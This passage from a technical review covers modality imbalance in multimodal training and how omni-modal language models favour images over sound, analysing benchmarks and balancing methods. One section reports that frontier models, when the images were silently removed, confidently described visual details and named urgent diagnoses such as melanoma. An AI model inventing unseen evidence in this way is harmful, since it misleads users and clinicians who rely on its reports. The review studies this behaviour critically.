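Several successors came out in 2024. MMPareto keeps a separate loss for each encoder, as Gradient-Blending does, but looks for an update direction that reduces all the losses at once. MLA trains the encoders in turn instead of together. Diagnosing & Re-learning partly resets encoders during training in an attempt to stop weak ones from learning noise.

Shen, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *AIM*, examined how such methods affect each encoder. The table gives each channel's accuracy in percent, and an asterisk marks the dominant channel in their experiments. PMR, like OGM-GE, adjusts gradients.

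| Training | CREMA-D, audio | CREMA-D, vision* | Kinetics-Sound, audio* | Kinetics-Sound, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each channel alone | 63.2 | 68.2 | 60.4 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary joint training | 58.7 | 66.6 | 58.6 | 30.4 |
| OGM-GE | 60.3 | 65.7 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| PMR | 59.0 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 33.1 |
| MLA | 61.3 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| AIM | 63.0 | 69.2 | 63.2 | 37.3 |

On Kinetics-Sound, joint training lowered the weaker encoder's score by 7 points and the dominant encoder's by 2. The three older remedies (OGM-GE, PMR and MLA) recovered between a third and a little over half of the weaker encoder's loss, but each lowered the dominant encoder's score further. On CREMA-D, only OGM-GE made the dominant encoder worse, while PMR and MLA improved both encoders, so the tradeoff is not as general as Shen and colleagues present it.

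Their explanation is that the older methods speed up or slow down a whole encoder, although some of its layers and weights learn more slowly than others. Damping the audio encoder therefore also holds back the parts of it that were already behind. AIM divides each encoder into four blocks. For each block, a small extra network picks out poorly trained weights and builds an auxiliary block from them. The original and auxiliary blocks then train together, and the loss at depth $d$ is

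$$L_d = \sum_m \left( r_d^m L_d^m + \tilde r_d^m \tilde L_d^m \right), \qquad r_d^m \propto e^{-s_d^m}$$

Here $L_d^m$ is the loss of modality $m$'s original block and $s_d^m$ is its performance, between 0 and 1. The tilde marks the auxiliary block, whose weight follows the same rule. Blocks that perform worse therefore get more weight, but at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as much as the best one. The total loss weights each depth by the standard deviation of the modalities' performance at that depth, divided by the mean. If sound and vision perform equally well at some depth, that depth adds nothing to the total loss.

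Early layers can't be expected to separate the classes as well as late ones. AIM therefore measures a block's performance by how far its output is from learned examples of each class at that depth, instead of comparing that output with the final label.

AIM raised overall accuracy from 67.5% to 81.3% on CREMA-D and from 65.0% to 72.4% on Kinetics-Sound. Without the auxiliary blocks, it reached 75.1% and 68.8%, so the blocks account for nearly half of the gain on each dataset. MLA was close behind, at 79.7% and 71.3%.

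### Is balance the right goal?

Two recent papers argue that a network should deliberately favour one channel. They are *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2025), which calls its method ARL, and *PDMP* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Their first author, Shicai Wei, is a different person from Yake Wei, who led the work on resampling.

ARL starts from a simple experiment on CREMA-D. The audio encoder was already ahead in joint training, but multiplying its gradient by five raised accuracy instead of lowering it. To explain this, the paper treats the prediction as a weighted sum of an audio score and a visual score, with weights $w_a$ and $w_v$ that add up to one. The expected squared error of such a prediction consists of squared bias, variance and unavoidable noise. The variance is

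$$w_a^2 V_a + w_v^2 V_v$$

where $V_a$ and $V_v$ are the variances of the two scores. It is smallest when $w_a / w_v = V_v / V_a$, so the steadier channel should count for more. If the visual score has three times the variance of the audio score, the best weights are 0.75 for audio and 0.25 for vision.

This derivation omits the covariance of the two scores, $C$. Including it changes the best ratio to $(V_v - C)/(V_a - C)$. A positive covariance moves the best ratio even further from equal weights. With variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of 0.5, the ratio rises from 3 to 5.

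A more serious problem is that a model can have low variance without being accurate. For example, a model that gives every clip the same answer has no variance. For classification, ARL replaces variance with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low whenever a model is confident, even if it is wrong. Huang, Wu and Yang found this overconfidence in the audio model on CREMA-D, so entropy may overstate how much weight audio should get.

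ARL multiplies each encoder's gradient by a factor between 1 and 2, using the larger factor for whichever channel falls short of its target share. It also adds a separate loss for each encoder to reduce bias. The table gives accuracy in percent for both methods and earlier ones. AVE contains 4,143 clips of audiovisual events, on which a visual-only model does far worse than an audio-only one.

| Method | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sound | AVE |
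|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 57.3 | 48.7 | 62.2 |
| Vision only | 62.2 | 52.4 | 31.4 |
| Ordinary joint training | 58.8 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| OGM-GE | 64.3 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| PMR | 65.1 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
| MLA | 73.2 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| ARL | 76.6 | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| PDMP | 80.2 | 72.2 | 71.3 |

PDMP ranks the channels by the accuracy of separately trained unimodal models instead of by variance. Its theoretical argument looks for scaling factors $u_a$ and $u_v$ that make the sum $u_a s_a + u_v s_v$ of the two scores as informative as possible about the label $y$, and concludes that

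$$\frac{u_a}{u_v} \propto \frac{I(s_a; y)}{I(s_v; y)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The paper cites two general results about information but doesn't show how they lead to this ratio, and it can't hold in general. Doubling every visual score leaves its information about the label unchanged, yet the best factor for vision is then half as large. The weaker claim that a more informative channel should usually count for more is plausible if the scores are on a similar scale.

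PDMP multiplies the gradient of the more accurate channel by a constant, usually 15. If the other channel gets ahead in joint training, PDMP divides that channel's gradient by 15. Otherwise, it multiplies that gradient by 15 as well.

Defenders of balancing can point out that on CREMA-D, PDMP boosts vision and suppresses sound because vision does better alone but sound gets ahead in joint training. OGM-GE also slows sound there, but less strongly. On AVE and VGG-Sound, PDMP scales both encoders equally, so it tests faster encoder training rather than unequal training. Raising the whole network's learning rate 15-fold gave 3.0 of the 5.1 points that PDMP gained on AVE.

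The two papers also differ on which channel to favor. ARL's opening experiment improved results on CREMA-D by boosting sound, while PDMP improved them by suppressing it. The channel ranking that PDMP relies on also varies between studies. Peng and colleagues found that the audio-only model was 11 points better than the visual-only one on CREMA-D, but in the table above it is 5 points worse, even though both groups used ResNet-18 and one frame per clip. With Peng and colleagues' ranking, PDMP would multiply the audio gradient by 15 instead of dividing it.

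In ARL's ablation on CREMA-D, adding the separate losses without unequal scaling raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.2%, nearly half of the full gain. These losses train both encoders more thoroughly, which most balancing methods also try to do.

The AVE results are the best evidence against balancing, because OGM-GE, PMR and AGM all did worse than ordinary joint training. But MLA gained nearly 5 points on the same data. The three methods that did worse all adjust the encoders' gradients, and slowing the audio encoder hurts performance when the frames contain so little useful information. The results are therefore stronger evidence against holding back a good encoder than against helping a weak one.

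Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "balance". If it means that both channels should contribute equally to the prediction, the critics are right, and Xu and colleagues agree. They recommend "relative balance", which allows for channels that contain different amounts of information. Balance can also mean that each encoder should learn about as much as it would alone. AIM's results suggest that this is compatible with high accuracy, and so do PDMP's results on VGG-Sound, where both of its encoders beat those of MLA.

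### The methods under common conditions

Each paper's comparison depends heavily on its settings. MLA's accuracy on CREMA-D is 79.7% in the AIM paper and 73.2% in the ARL paper, which trained MLA for 100 epochs instead of 150 and used larger batches to match the other methods. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

BalanceBenchmark, by Xu and colleagues, compares 17 methods on seven datasets, with all methods using the same encoders and training schedule within each dataset. The table shows percent accuracy for the four families described above and two other methods. UMT trains each encoder to imitate a separately trained unimodal model.

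| Method | Kinetics-Sound | CREMA-D | VGG-Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 65.6 | 65.5 | 48.1 |
| Gradient-Blending | 68.8 | 71.6 | 51.4 |
| OGM | 67.0 | 67.8 | 48.3 |
| Learning speeds (Greedy) | 66.8 | 66.5 | 48.7 |
| Resampling | 68.0 | 75.9 | 48.3 |
| UMT | 68.6 | 67.5 | 51.6 |
| MMPareto | 74.6 | 80.0 | 49.4 |

MMPareto came first on Kinetics-Sound and CREMA-D by about 4 points, clearly ahead of the older methods. On VGG-Sound, which is much larger, Gradient-Blending came second of the 17 methods, behind UMT. OGM's gain of 0.2 points on that dataset could be due to chance. The top three methods in the table all give each encoder its own training signal, which seems to work more reliably than slowing one encoder down.

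Even when methods are compared under the same settings, a fixed schedule can suit one better than another. Xu and colleagues found that methods that adjust gradients or the optimisation process needed on average twice as much computation as those that change the training objective. They concluded that no method performed well while using little computation.

Balancing looks less useful when one channel performs much better than the others. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of opinion videos, a text-only model reached 80.6%, and only three of the 16 methods tested beat it.

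*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, from September 2026, tested four balancing methods (OGM-GE, AGM, PMR and ReconBoost) on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, with a separate learning-rate search for each method and five runs per result. With text and video, the best gain from any of them over ordinary late fusion was 1.2 points on CMU-MOSI and 0.8 on CMU-MOSEI. Training each encoder separately before joint training gained 1.4 and 1.2 points. With sound and video on CMU-MOSI, every balancing method did worse than late fusion.

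These networks received precomputed features for all three modalities, so their encoders had less to gain from better training than encoders trained from raw frames. The result is good evidence about sentiment analysis but doesn't disprove the large gains on CREMA-D. The study also left out MMPareto and MLA.

Its synthetic experiments show a more general weakness in OGM-GE. The method responds to how fast a modality fits the training data, so it can't distinguish an informative modality from a misleading one that fits equally fast. In one experiment, the fast modality was truly informative, and suppressing it lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4%. In another, the fast modality predicted the labels only during training. OGM-GE correctly suppressed it, just as strongly as in the first experiment, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%.

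The paper proposes judging each channel by its accuracy on held-out data instead. But in its test with real data, fusion weights chosen this way did no better than weights based on the training loss. The paper also calculates that choosing the best weights for each clip, rather than one set for all clips, could raise accuracy on CMU-MOSI from 79.9% to 88.6%. The 88.6% figure is an upper limit because the weights are chosen using the true labels.

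### What reweighting cannot add

All of these methods work with the clips already in the training set. They can recover visual information that joint training left unused, such as a clearly visible dog that the network ignored because the bark was in the audio. The visual-only model's accuracy roughly indicates how much they can recover. On Kinetics-Sound, that model scored 37.8%, and AIM brought the visual encoder to 37.3%.

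A different training method can't make up for clips that nobody collected. If only 10 of 100 training clips require vision, multiplying their weight by nine gives them as much influence as the other 90, but the network still trains on only ten different scenes. If every dog in those scenes stands in a sunny garden, the extra weight may teach the encoder to recognise gardens. Clips that need both channels are a particular problem because repeating one input alone can't teach a network to match a jaw's movement with a bark. In a synthetic task where neither input was informative alone, OGM reduced accuracy from 88% to 76%.

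Information from outside the dataset can have a larger effect than any of these training rules. In the ARL paper, Wei and colleagues also tested Swin-Base, a larger network pretrained on the labelled images of ImageNet-22k. With ordinary joint training, it scored 77.7% on CREMA-D, 82.3% on Kinetics-Sound and 84.5% on AVE. ARL with the small network trained from scratch scored 1, 8 and 12 points lower, respectively. The larger network's size probably explains some of this difference, and adding ARL to that network still raised its scores by 2 to 7 points.

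## Do current large multimodal models show the same problem?

An omni-modal model is a large language model that accepts text, images or video, and audio. People mostly use such a model without training it on their own dataset, so bias in the benchmark and bias in the training data have separate effects. A biased benchmark can make the model look better than it is, and biased training data can make it neglect a channel. Studies from 2025 and 2026 document the first effect well. They also show that models favour some channels over others, but it is much less clear that the training data cause this.

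### Benchmarks that a silent video can answer

In May 2026, *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models*, a paper by researchers at the AI company StepFun, tested how much of nine audiovisual benchmarks a model can solve without sound. Qwen3-VL, a vision-only model, scored 53.64% on Daily-Omni, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also received the soundtrack, scored 51.51%.

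However, Qwen3-VL has 30 billion parameters and the other model has 7 billion, so the table also includes Qwen3-Omni, which accepts sound and matches Qwen3-VL in size and generation. The table shows the percentage scores on all questions in the seven benchmarks that the researchers later filtered.

| Benchmark | Questions | Left after filtering | Vision only, 30B | With sound, 7B | With sound, 30B |
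|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 1,197 | 237 | 53.6 | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| IntentBench | 2,689 | 660 | 55.9 | 51.1 | 57.4 |
| Video-Holmes | 1,837 | 885 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 42.4 |
| WorldSense | 3,172 | 875 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| OmniBench | 1,142 | 417 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| UNO-Bench | 1,000 | 228 | 31.2 | 30.5 | 41.1 |
| OmniVideoBench | 1,000 | 318 | 30.8 | 33.7 | 38.5 |

The vision-only model beats the smaller model with sound on five of the seven benchmarks. The larger model with sound beats the vision-only model on all seven, by 1 to 13 points. Both 30B models have versions that reason at length before answering, and of those, the one with sound leads by 8 to 20 points. Some of the lead may come from other differences in training. Testing Qwen3-Omni with the soundtrack muted could check this.

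To build OmniClean, a version of the benchmarks with fewer visual shortcuts, the researchers gave the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 16 attempts at each question without sound. If any attempt was right, they removed the question. Of the 12,037 questions in these seven benchmarks, 3,620 remained. (They kept all of AV-Odyssey, because some of its answer options are sounds, and all of CG-AV-Counting, because filtering would have left too few questions.)

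One correct answer in 16 attempts is weak evidence that a question can be answered from the picture alone. With four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance ($1 - 0.75^{16}$) of being right at least once. The rule removed 80% of the questions on Daily-Omni, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored only 55% there. A model would get that score if it could reliably answer about 40% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest. Requiring at least eight correct attempts would remove only about 3% of the questions on which a model guesses.

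The remaining questions are also unusual. If the model had guessed at random, nearly all of them would have been removed, so it must have kept giving wrong answers to many of them with some confidence. The standard version of Qwen3-VL was not used in the filtering, but it scored 1% on the remaining Daily-Omni questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The pictures apparently mislead both versions. Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 58% to 31% on the same selection. Part of that drop comes from removing questions it had answered correctly from the pictures, and part may come from keeping questions whose pictures mislead it too.

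The filter hardly worked on Video-Holmes, a benchmark of questions about suspense films. The reasoning model had failed all 16 attempts at every remaining question, but it got 33% of them right when the researchers scored it again. If it had a one-in-three chance of answering each question correctly, it would fail all 16 attempts on only about 0.15% of them. The researchers used each benchmark's official settings for scoring, so a difference in settings may explain the result.

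### Answers without any picture

Muting a video leaves the question in place, and the wording alone may give away the answer, as it did in early visual question answering. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images or videos from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3), and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them:

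$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}}$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks toward the top of that range.

The mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 60% with images and guesses blindly without them has a mirage score of 42%. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without has a mirage score of 75%, which falls to 64% after subtracting the 25 points expected by chance from both accuracies. Blind guessing among four options can produce a mirage score of 70% only if accuracy with images is no higher than 36%.

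A second experiment gives better evidence of bias in the data because it trains a model on only one channel. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On the held-out test questions, this text-only model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model was released a year before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test answers. The questions themselves must therefore contain patterns that predict the answers.

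The models seldom mentioned that the image was missing. On a separate set of questions without images, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5.1 became less accurate when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess. A developer who tests a benchmark with such a prompt may therefore underestimate how much of it a model can answer from text. The invented details are also a risk in medicine. Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack when it was asked for a diagnosis from skin photos, heart traces and other images that it had never received.

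### Which channel do the models handle better?

A model can handle sound well even if a benchmark doesn't require it to. In August 2025, Zverev and colleagues tested eleven models on VGGSounder clips without background music, giving each model the soundtrack alone, the frames alone, or both. Four of the models had been fine-tuned on VGG-Sound, and the other seven were general-purpose models without that training.

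A model scores a hit on a clip if at least one of its predicted labels is correct for the channel under test. The modality confusion score for sound is

$$\mu_a = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{clips right from sound alone but wrong from both}}{\text{all clips}}$$

and $\mu_v$ is the same for vision. The table gives six of the eleven models, with all values in percent. The first two are fine-tuned.

| Model | Hits, sound | Hits, vision | F1, sound | F1, vision | $\mu_a$ | $\mu_v$ |
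|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | 67.1 | 56.4 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Equi-AV | 57.1 | 33.3 | 33.7 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.8 | 51.8 | 14.2 | 42.0 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.4 | 73.3 | 19.4 | 54.9 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 40.8 | 50.3 | 14.5 | 5.4 |
| Ola | 57.5 | 24.8 | 48.5 | 26.5 | 17.3 | 6.2 |

All four fine-tuned models have more hits from sound than from vision, as expected after training on a dataset biased toward sound. Five of the seven general-purpose models do better with vision by F1, but only the three Gemini models do by hits. The measures probably disagree because VGGSounder has more audible labels than visible ones, so a single guess from the soundtrack has more chances to match. The Gemini models do better with vision on both measures, VideoLLaMA 2 does so only by F1, and Ola does better with sound on both.

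The confusion scores are also easy to misread. According to the paper's text, when models receive both channels, most general-purpose models lose more correct answers from sound than from video, and most fine-tuned models lose more from video. But in the published scores, three of the four fine-tuned models lose more from sound. One reason is that a model with many correct answers from sound has more of them to lose. Gemini 1.5 Pro's $\mu_a$ of 2.7 looks small, but the model was right from sound on only 33% of clips, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

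Dividing each confusion score by the matching hit rate corrects for this, though only roughly, because the two may not cover exactly the same clips. After this correction, Gemini 1.5 Flash loses 43% of its correct answers from sound and 8% of those from vision. All seven general-purpose models lose a larger share of their correct answers from sound, some by a small margin, while three of the four fine-tuned models lose a larger share of those from vision. The corrected results do agree with the paper's text.

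In June 2026, *AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 newer models on matched tasks and found a similar weakness. In one pair of tasks, a model has to identify several things at once, either in a recording or in a picture. Twenty-five models did better with the picture, one did better with the recording, and two scored zero on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, scored 43% on recordings and 59% on pictures. Six people who tried some of the tasks also did worse on recordings, but by a smaller margin, scoring 86% on recordings and 95% on pictures.

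The gap was wider on questions about the volume, colour or other properties of simple, unfamiliar stimuli. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% on the sounds and 63% on the images and videos, compared with 86% and 92% for people. But the stronger channel can depend on the test. Ola did much better with sound than with vision on VGGSounder, yet scored 31% on the recordings with several sounds and 45% on the pictures.

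### Which channel do they follow in a conflict?

*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, April 2026) tested ten omni-modal models on 1,000 samples. Each sample combined a written statement, an image and a sound from three different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. For example, a sample might pair a statement that a bird is squawking with a picture of a train and the sound of a violin. The model had to choose which of the three labels best described what the sample was "mainly about", so its answer could match only one of the inputs.

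The modality selection rate is the share of samples in which the model's answer matches a given modality:

$$\mathrm{MSR}(m) = \frac{\text{answers that match } m}{\text{all samples}}$$

An even split would give each modality 33%. Every model chose the sound in fewer than 21% of samples, and most did so in 10% or fewer. Eight of the ten models chose the image in more than half of samples, including Gemini 3 Flash (82%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (72%). The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text in 52% of samples. In tests with only two modalities, all ten models chose images more often than text or sound, and text more often than sound.

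None of these answers is wrong, because the three inputs are equally valid. A person could reasonably decide that a picture of a train with violin music is mainly about the train. The model must also choose one of the options, so its answer can't show whether it detected the conflict.

Piao, Chen and colleagues (*Tri-PvP*, September 2026) removed both restrictions. They tested five models on 8,000 samples, using open-ended questions that avoided words like "see" and "hear". They counted a response as unbiased if it acknowledged the conflict or reported all three inputs without choosing between them. They also noted that earlier tests had compared different kinds of evidence, since images were mostly photographs, text can only contain statements, and sound was a mixture of recordings and speech. In their test, an image could be a photograph of a cat or a written sentence about one, and a sound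 could be a meow or a spoken sentence.

That gives four combinations of image and sound for each model, or 20 cases. Following the image was the most common response in 18 of them, and both exceptions came from Qwen2.5-Omni. Following the sound was the least common of the three single-channel preferences in 18 cases. The models rarely acknowledged the conflict when the image was a photograph. Their tendency to follow the image therefore doesn't depend on a forced choice or on the words "mainly about".

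However, the results depended heavily on the kind of evidence. When the image was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed a recorded sound in 0.9% of samples but a spoken statement in 25.4%. Most models were also more likely to follow photographs than images of text. A conflict test that uses only animal noises and engine sounds may therefore find more neglect of audio than one that uses speech.

Zverev and colleagues had found a related difference on VGGSounder. Using sound alone, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro had F1 scores about 24 points higher on clips with a voice-over, while the fine-tuned models' scores were 11 to 12 points lower. But speech is one of the classes, so a model can score well on these clips just by recognising that somebody is talking.

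The order of the inputs matters too. With an image of text and a spoken statement, Gemma 4 followed the image in 76% of samples when it came first and in 17% when it came between the others. Averaged over all six orders, Gemma 4 still followed the image most often. The model version may matter as well. The standard Qwen3-Omni followed text most often in the April test, while the reasoning version mostly followed images in September. A selection rate from one prompt format is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in another.

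### Hearing a sound without using it

A model with a low selection rate for sound may still be able to recognise sounds. Suppose a model identifies 95% of barks from audio alone but always follows the picture when the two conflict. Its selection rate for sound is zero, the same as that of a model with a broken audio encoder. To tell the two models apart, one has to test each sound on its own and look at the conflicts in which the model had recognised both inputs.

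Measuring a model's uncertainty is another way to separate ability from preference. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that models become less likely to follow a modality as their uncertainty about it grows relative to the other. At some difference in uncertainty, a model is equally likely to follow either. If a model is equally uncertain about a bark and a picture of a cat but usually answers "cat", its ability to recognise the two inputs doesn't explain its preference for vision.

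*Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports cases in which models recognised a sound correctly but failed to use it. A model could extract the relevant information when asked directly about a recording, but often answered incorrectly when the question involved both the recording and a video. As the researchers added modalities, accuracy on such combined questions fell sharply while recognition held up.

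One remedy is to have the model describe the sound and picture in words before it answers, while still giving it the original input. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 46.5% to 51.7% on OmniBench and from 39.2% to 45.7% on WorldSense. A small version of Gemma 4 improved from 27.1% to 40.5% on OmniBench. It reached only 31.4% when it reasoned and corrected its first answer without such descriptions, so extra computation explains at most about a third of the gain.

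Some of the errors still come from imperfect audio recognition. In another comparison, correct descriptions of the sound raised accuracy by 13 points, while the model's own descriptions raised it by up to 8. If both are equally easy to use, more than half of the possible gain comes from information that the model already had but wasn't using, and the rest from sounds it misidentified or left out of its descriptions.

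Reducing a model's reliance on the picture isn't enough to make it use the sound. Piao and colleagues tried contrastive decoding, which compares a model's scores for the next word with and without certain inputs. They boosted words that Gemma 4 gave high scores to from the sound alone and penalised words that it gave high scores to from all inputs together. When an image of text conflicted with a spoken statement, the share of responses that followed the image fell from 75% to 39%. Most of this shift was towards responses that acknowledged the conflict. Responses that followed the sound remained less common than those that followed any other single channel.

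### What happens when the training data change?

The StepFun researchers also used OmniClean to test different kinds of training data. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on equal amounts of audio, image, video and text-only data, in which no example was meant to combine sound with a picture. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following the required format, and 72% of the questions combined sound with an image or video. The third stage trained the model on its own filtered answers to synthetic audiovisual questions.

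| Training so far | Average over nine benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 24.9 |
| Balanced two-channel data | 26.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly on combined data | 31.4 |
| The model's own filtered answers | 31.0 |

Balancing the amounts of data thus gave a gain of only 1.6 points. The largest improvement came with questions that combined the channels, but the second stage also changed the training method. Reinforcement learning on the two-channel data alone would show how much of the 4.9-point gain came from the method.

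A smaller experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. The researchers fine-tuned the original model directly on the synthetic audiovisual questions for 60 steps, using supervised training as in the first stage. The average rose by 1.9 to 3.2 points, depending on how strictly they had filtered the data, a larger gain than balanced two-channel data produced. However, the synthetic answers came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so training on them may have passed on some of the benefits of that stage.

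It is also unclear how much of the improvement involves sound. Over the first two stages, the score on Video-Holmes rose from 24% to 47%, contributing 2.5 points to the 6.5-point rise in the average score across benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe Video-Holmes as mainly a test of visual reasoning, and it is the benchmark where vision-only models could still answer many questions after filtering. The model may therefore have become better at visual reasoning rather than at using sound. On OmniVideoBench, its score fell from 28% to 21%.

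Wu, Kale and Raghunathan made a cleaner comparison for text and images in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (October 2025). They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same text tasks and image tasks. One version received the tasks as separate examples. The other received a text task and an unrelated image task in the same prompt and was instructed to answer both.

They expected the second arrangement to help because of how attention works in these models. The model computes a raw score for each piece of the input, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Suppose each piece of text has a raw score of 5 and each piece of an image has a raw score of 2. If an input contains only text or only images, this gap has no effect, because softmax depends only on how scores differ within the same input. If an input contains one piece of each, the text receives 95%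 of the attention. Training on text and images separately therefore provides no signal to correct the gap.

The prediction was largely right. Separate examples hardly reduced the attention imbalance, while combined examples reduced it by 34% and doubled how often the model detected contradictions between text and image. Scores on four sets of difficult image questions rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points. The amount and content of the data were the same, so the improvement must have come from the arrangement.

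Another explanation is still possible, because an instruction to answer two tasks may teach a model to check every part of a prompt, whatever the modality. The account of attention is also incomplete, since even a separate image task contains a written instruction and so presents text and images together. The experiment involved no sound, so it can't show whether the same change would help a model that neglects its audio input.

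### Data, language models and encoders

Both experiments fine-tuned models that were already trained, so they show that new data can reduce an imbalance but not that the original data caused it. An imbalance can also come from the network a model was built on, and later training can still reduce it.

Most omni-modal models use a language model to produce their answers, which could favour text over the other inputs. An and colleagues found some evidence for this when they inserted text unrelated to the question and it still received much more attention than the sound or video. But in the April 2026 conflict test, all ten models followed images rather than text when given only those two. The design may help explain why models follow text over sound, but not why they follow images over text. Attention is evidently not a reliable guide to which input determines the answer.

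The order of training may also cause modality bias. InternOmni seems to have inherited its bias toward vision from the vision-language model it was built from. If so, its bias depends on its earlier training as well as the proportions of its final training data.

Piao and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how the encoders are trained. Developers usually train image encoders to recognise what a picture shows, but they start many audio encoders on speech recognition, which rewards getting the words right. This would explain why Gemma 4 followed spoken statements far more often than recorded sounds. The hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would require replacing the audio encoder with one trained on everyday sounds and repeating the conflict test. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data, because an encoder trained for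 speech recognition has also been trained mostly on speech.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference* (2025) lists further explanations from earlier work on image-text models. Multimodal training may overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, knowledge from different modalities may conflict, and a model may pick up accidental correlations. Only the last explanation points directly to biased data. The shrinking error signal that holds back the weaker encoder in small classifiers could also occur in large models, but none of these studies measured it.

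Researchers have also looked inside the models for the source of the preference, with mixed results. Yan and colleagues and Piao and colleagues each trained simple classifiers on the activity in each layer of a model to predict which modality it would follow. Yan and colleagues found that the preference emerges in the middle and later layers, while Piao and colleagues could in most cases predict it better than chance within the first two. The two groups used different models and different kinds of samples, and their classifiers can show where the preference is detectable but not what produced it.

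An and colleagues leave the root causes open but suggest the language-centred design, the pretraining data and the difficulty of aligning different inputs as possible sources. To isolate the effect of the data, an experiment could train the same language model and encoders several times from the same starting point, changing only how often the answer depends on sound. Testing each version on single sounds as well as conflicting inputs would help separate changes in how well the model recognises sounds from changes in which input it favours.
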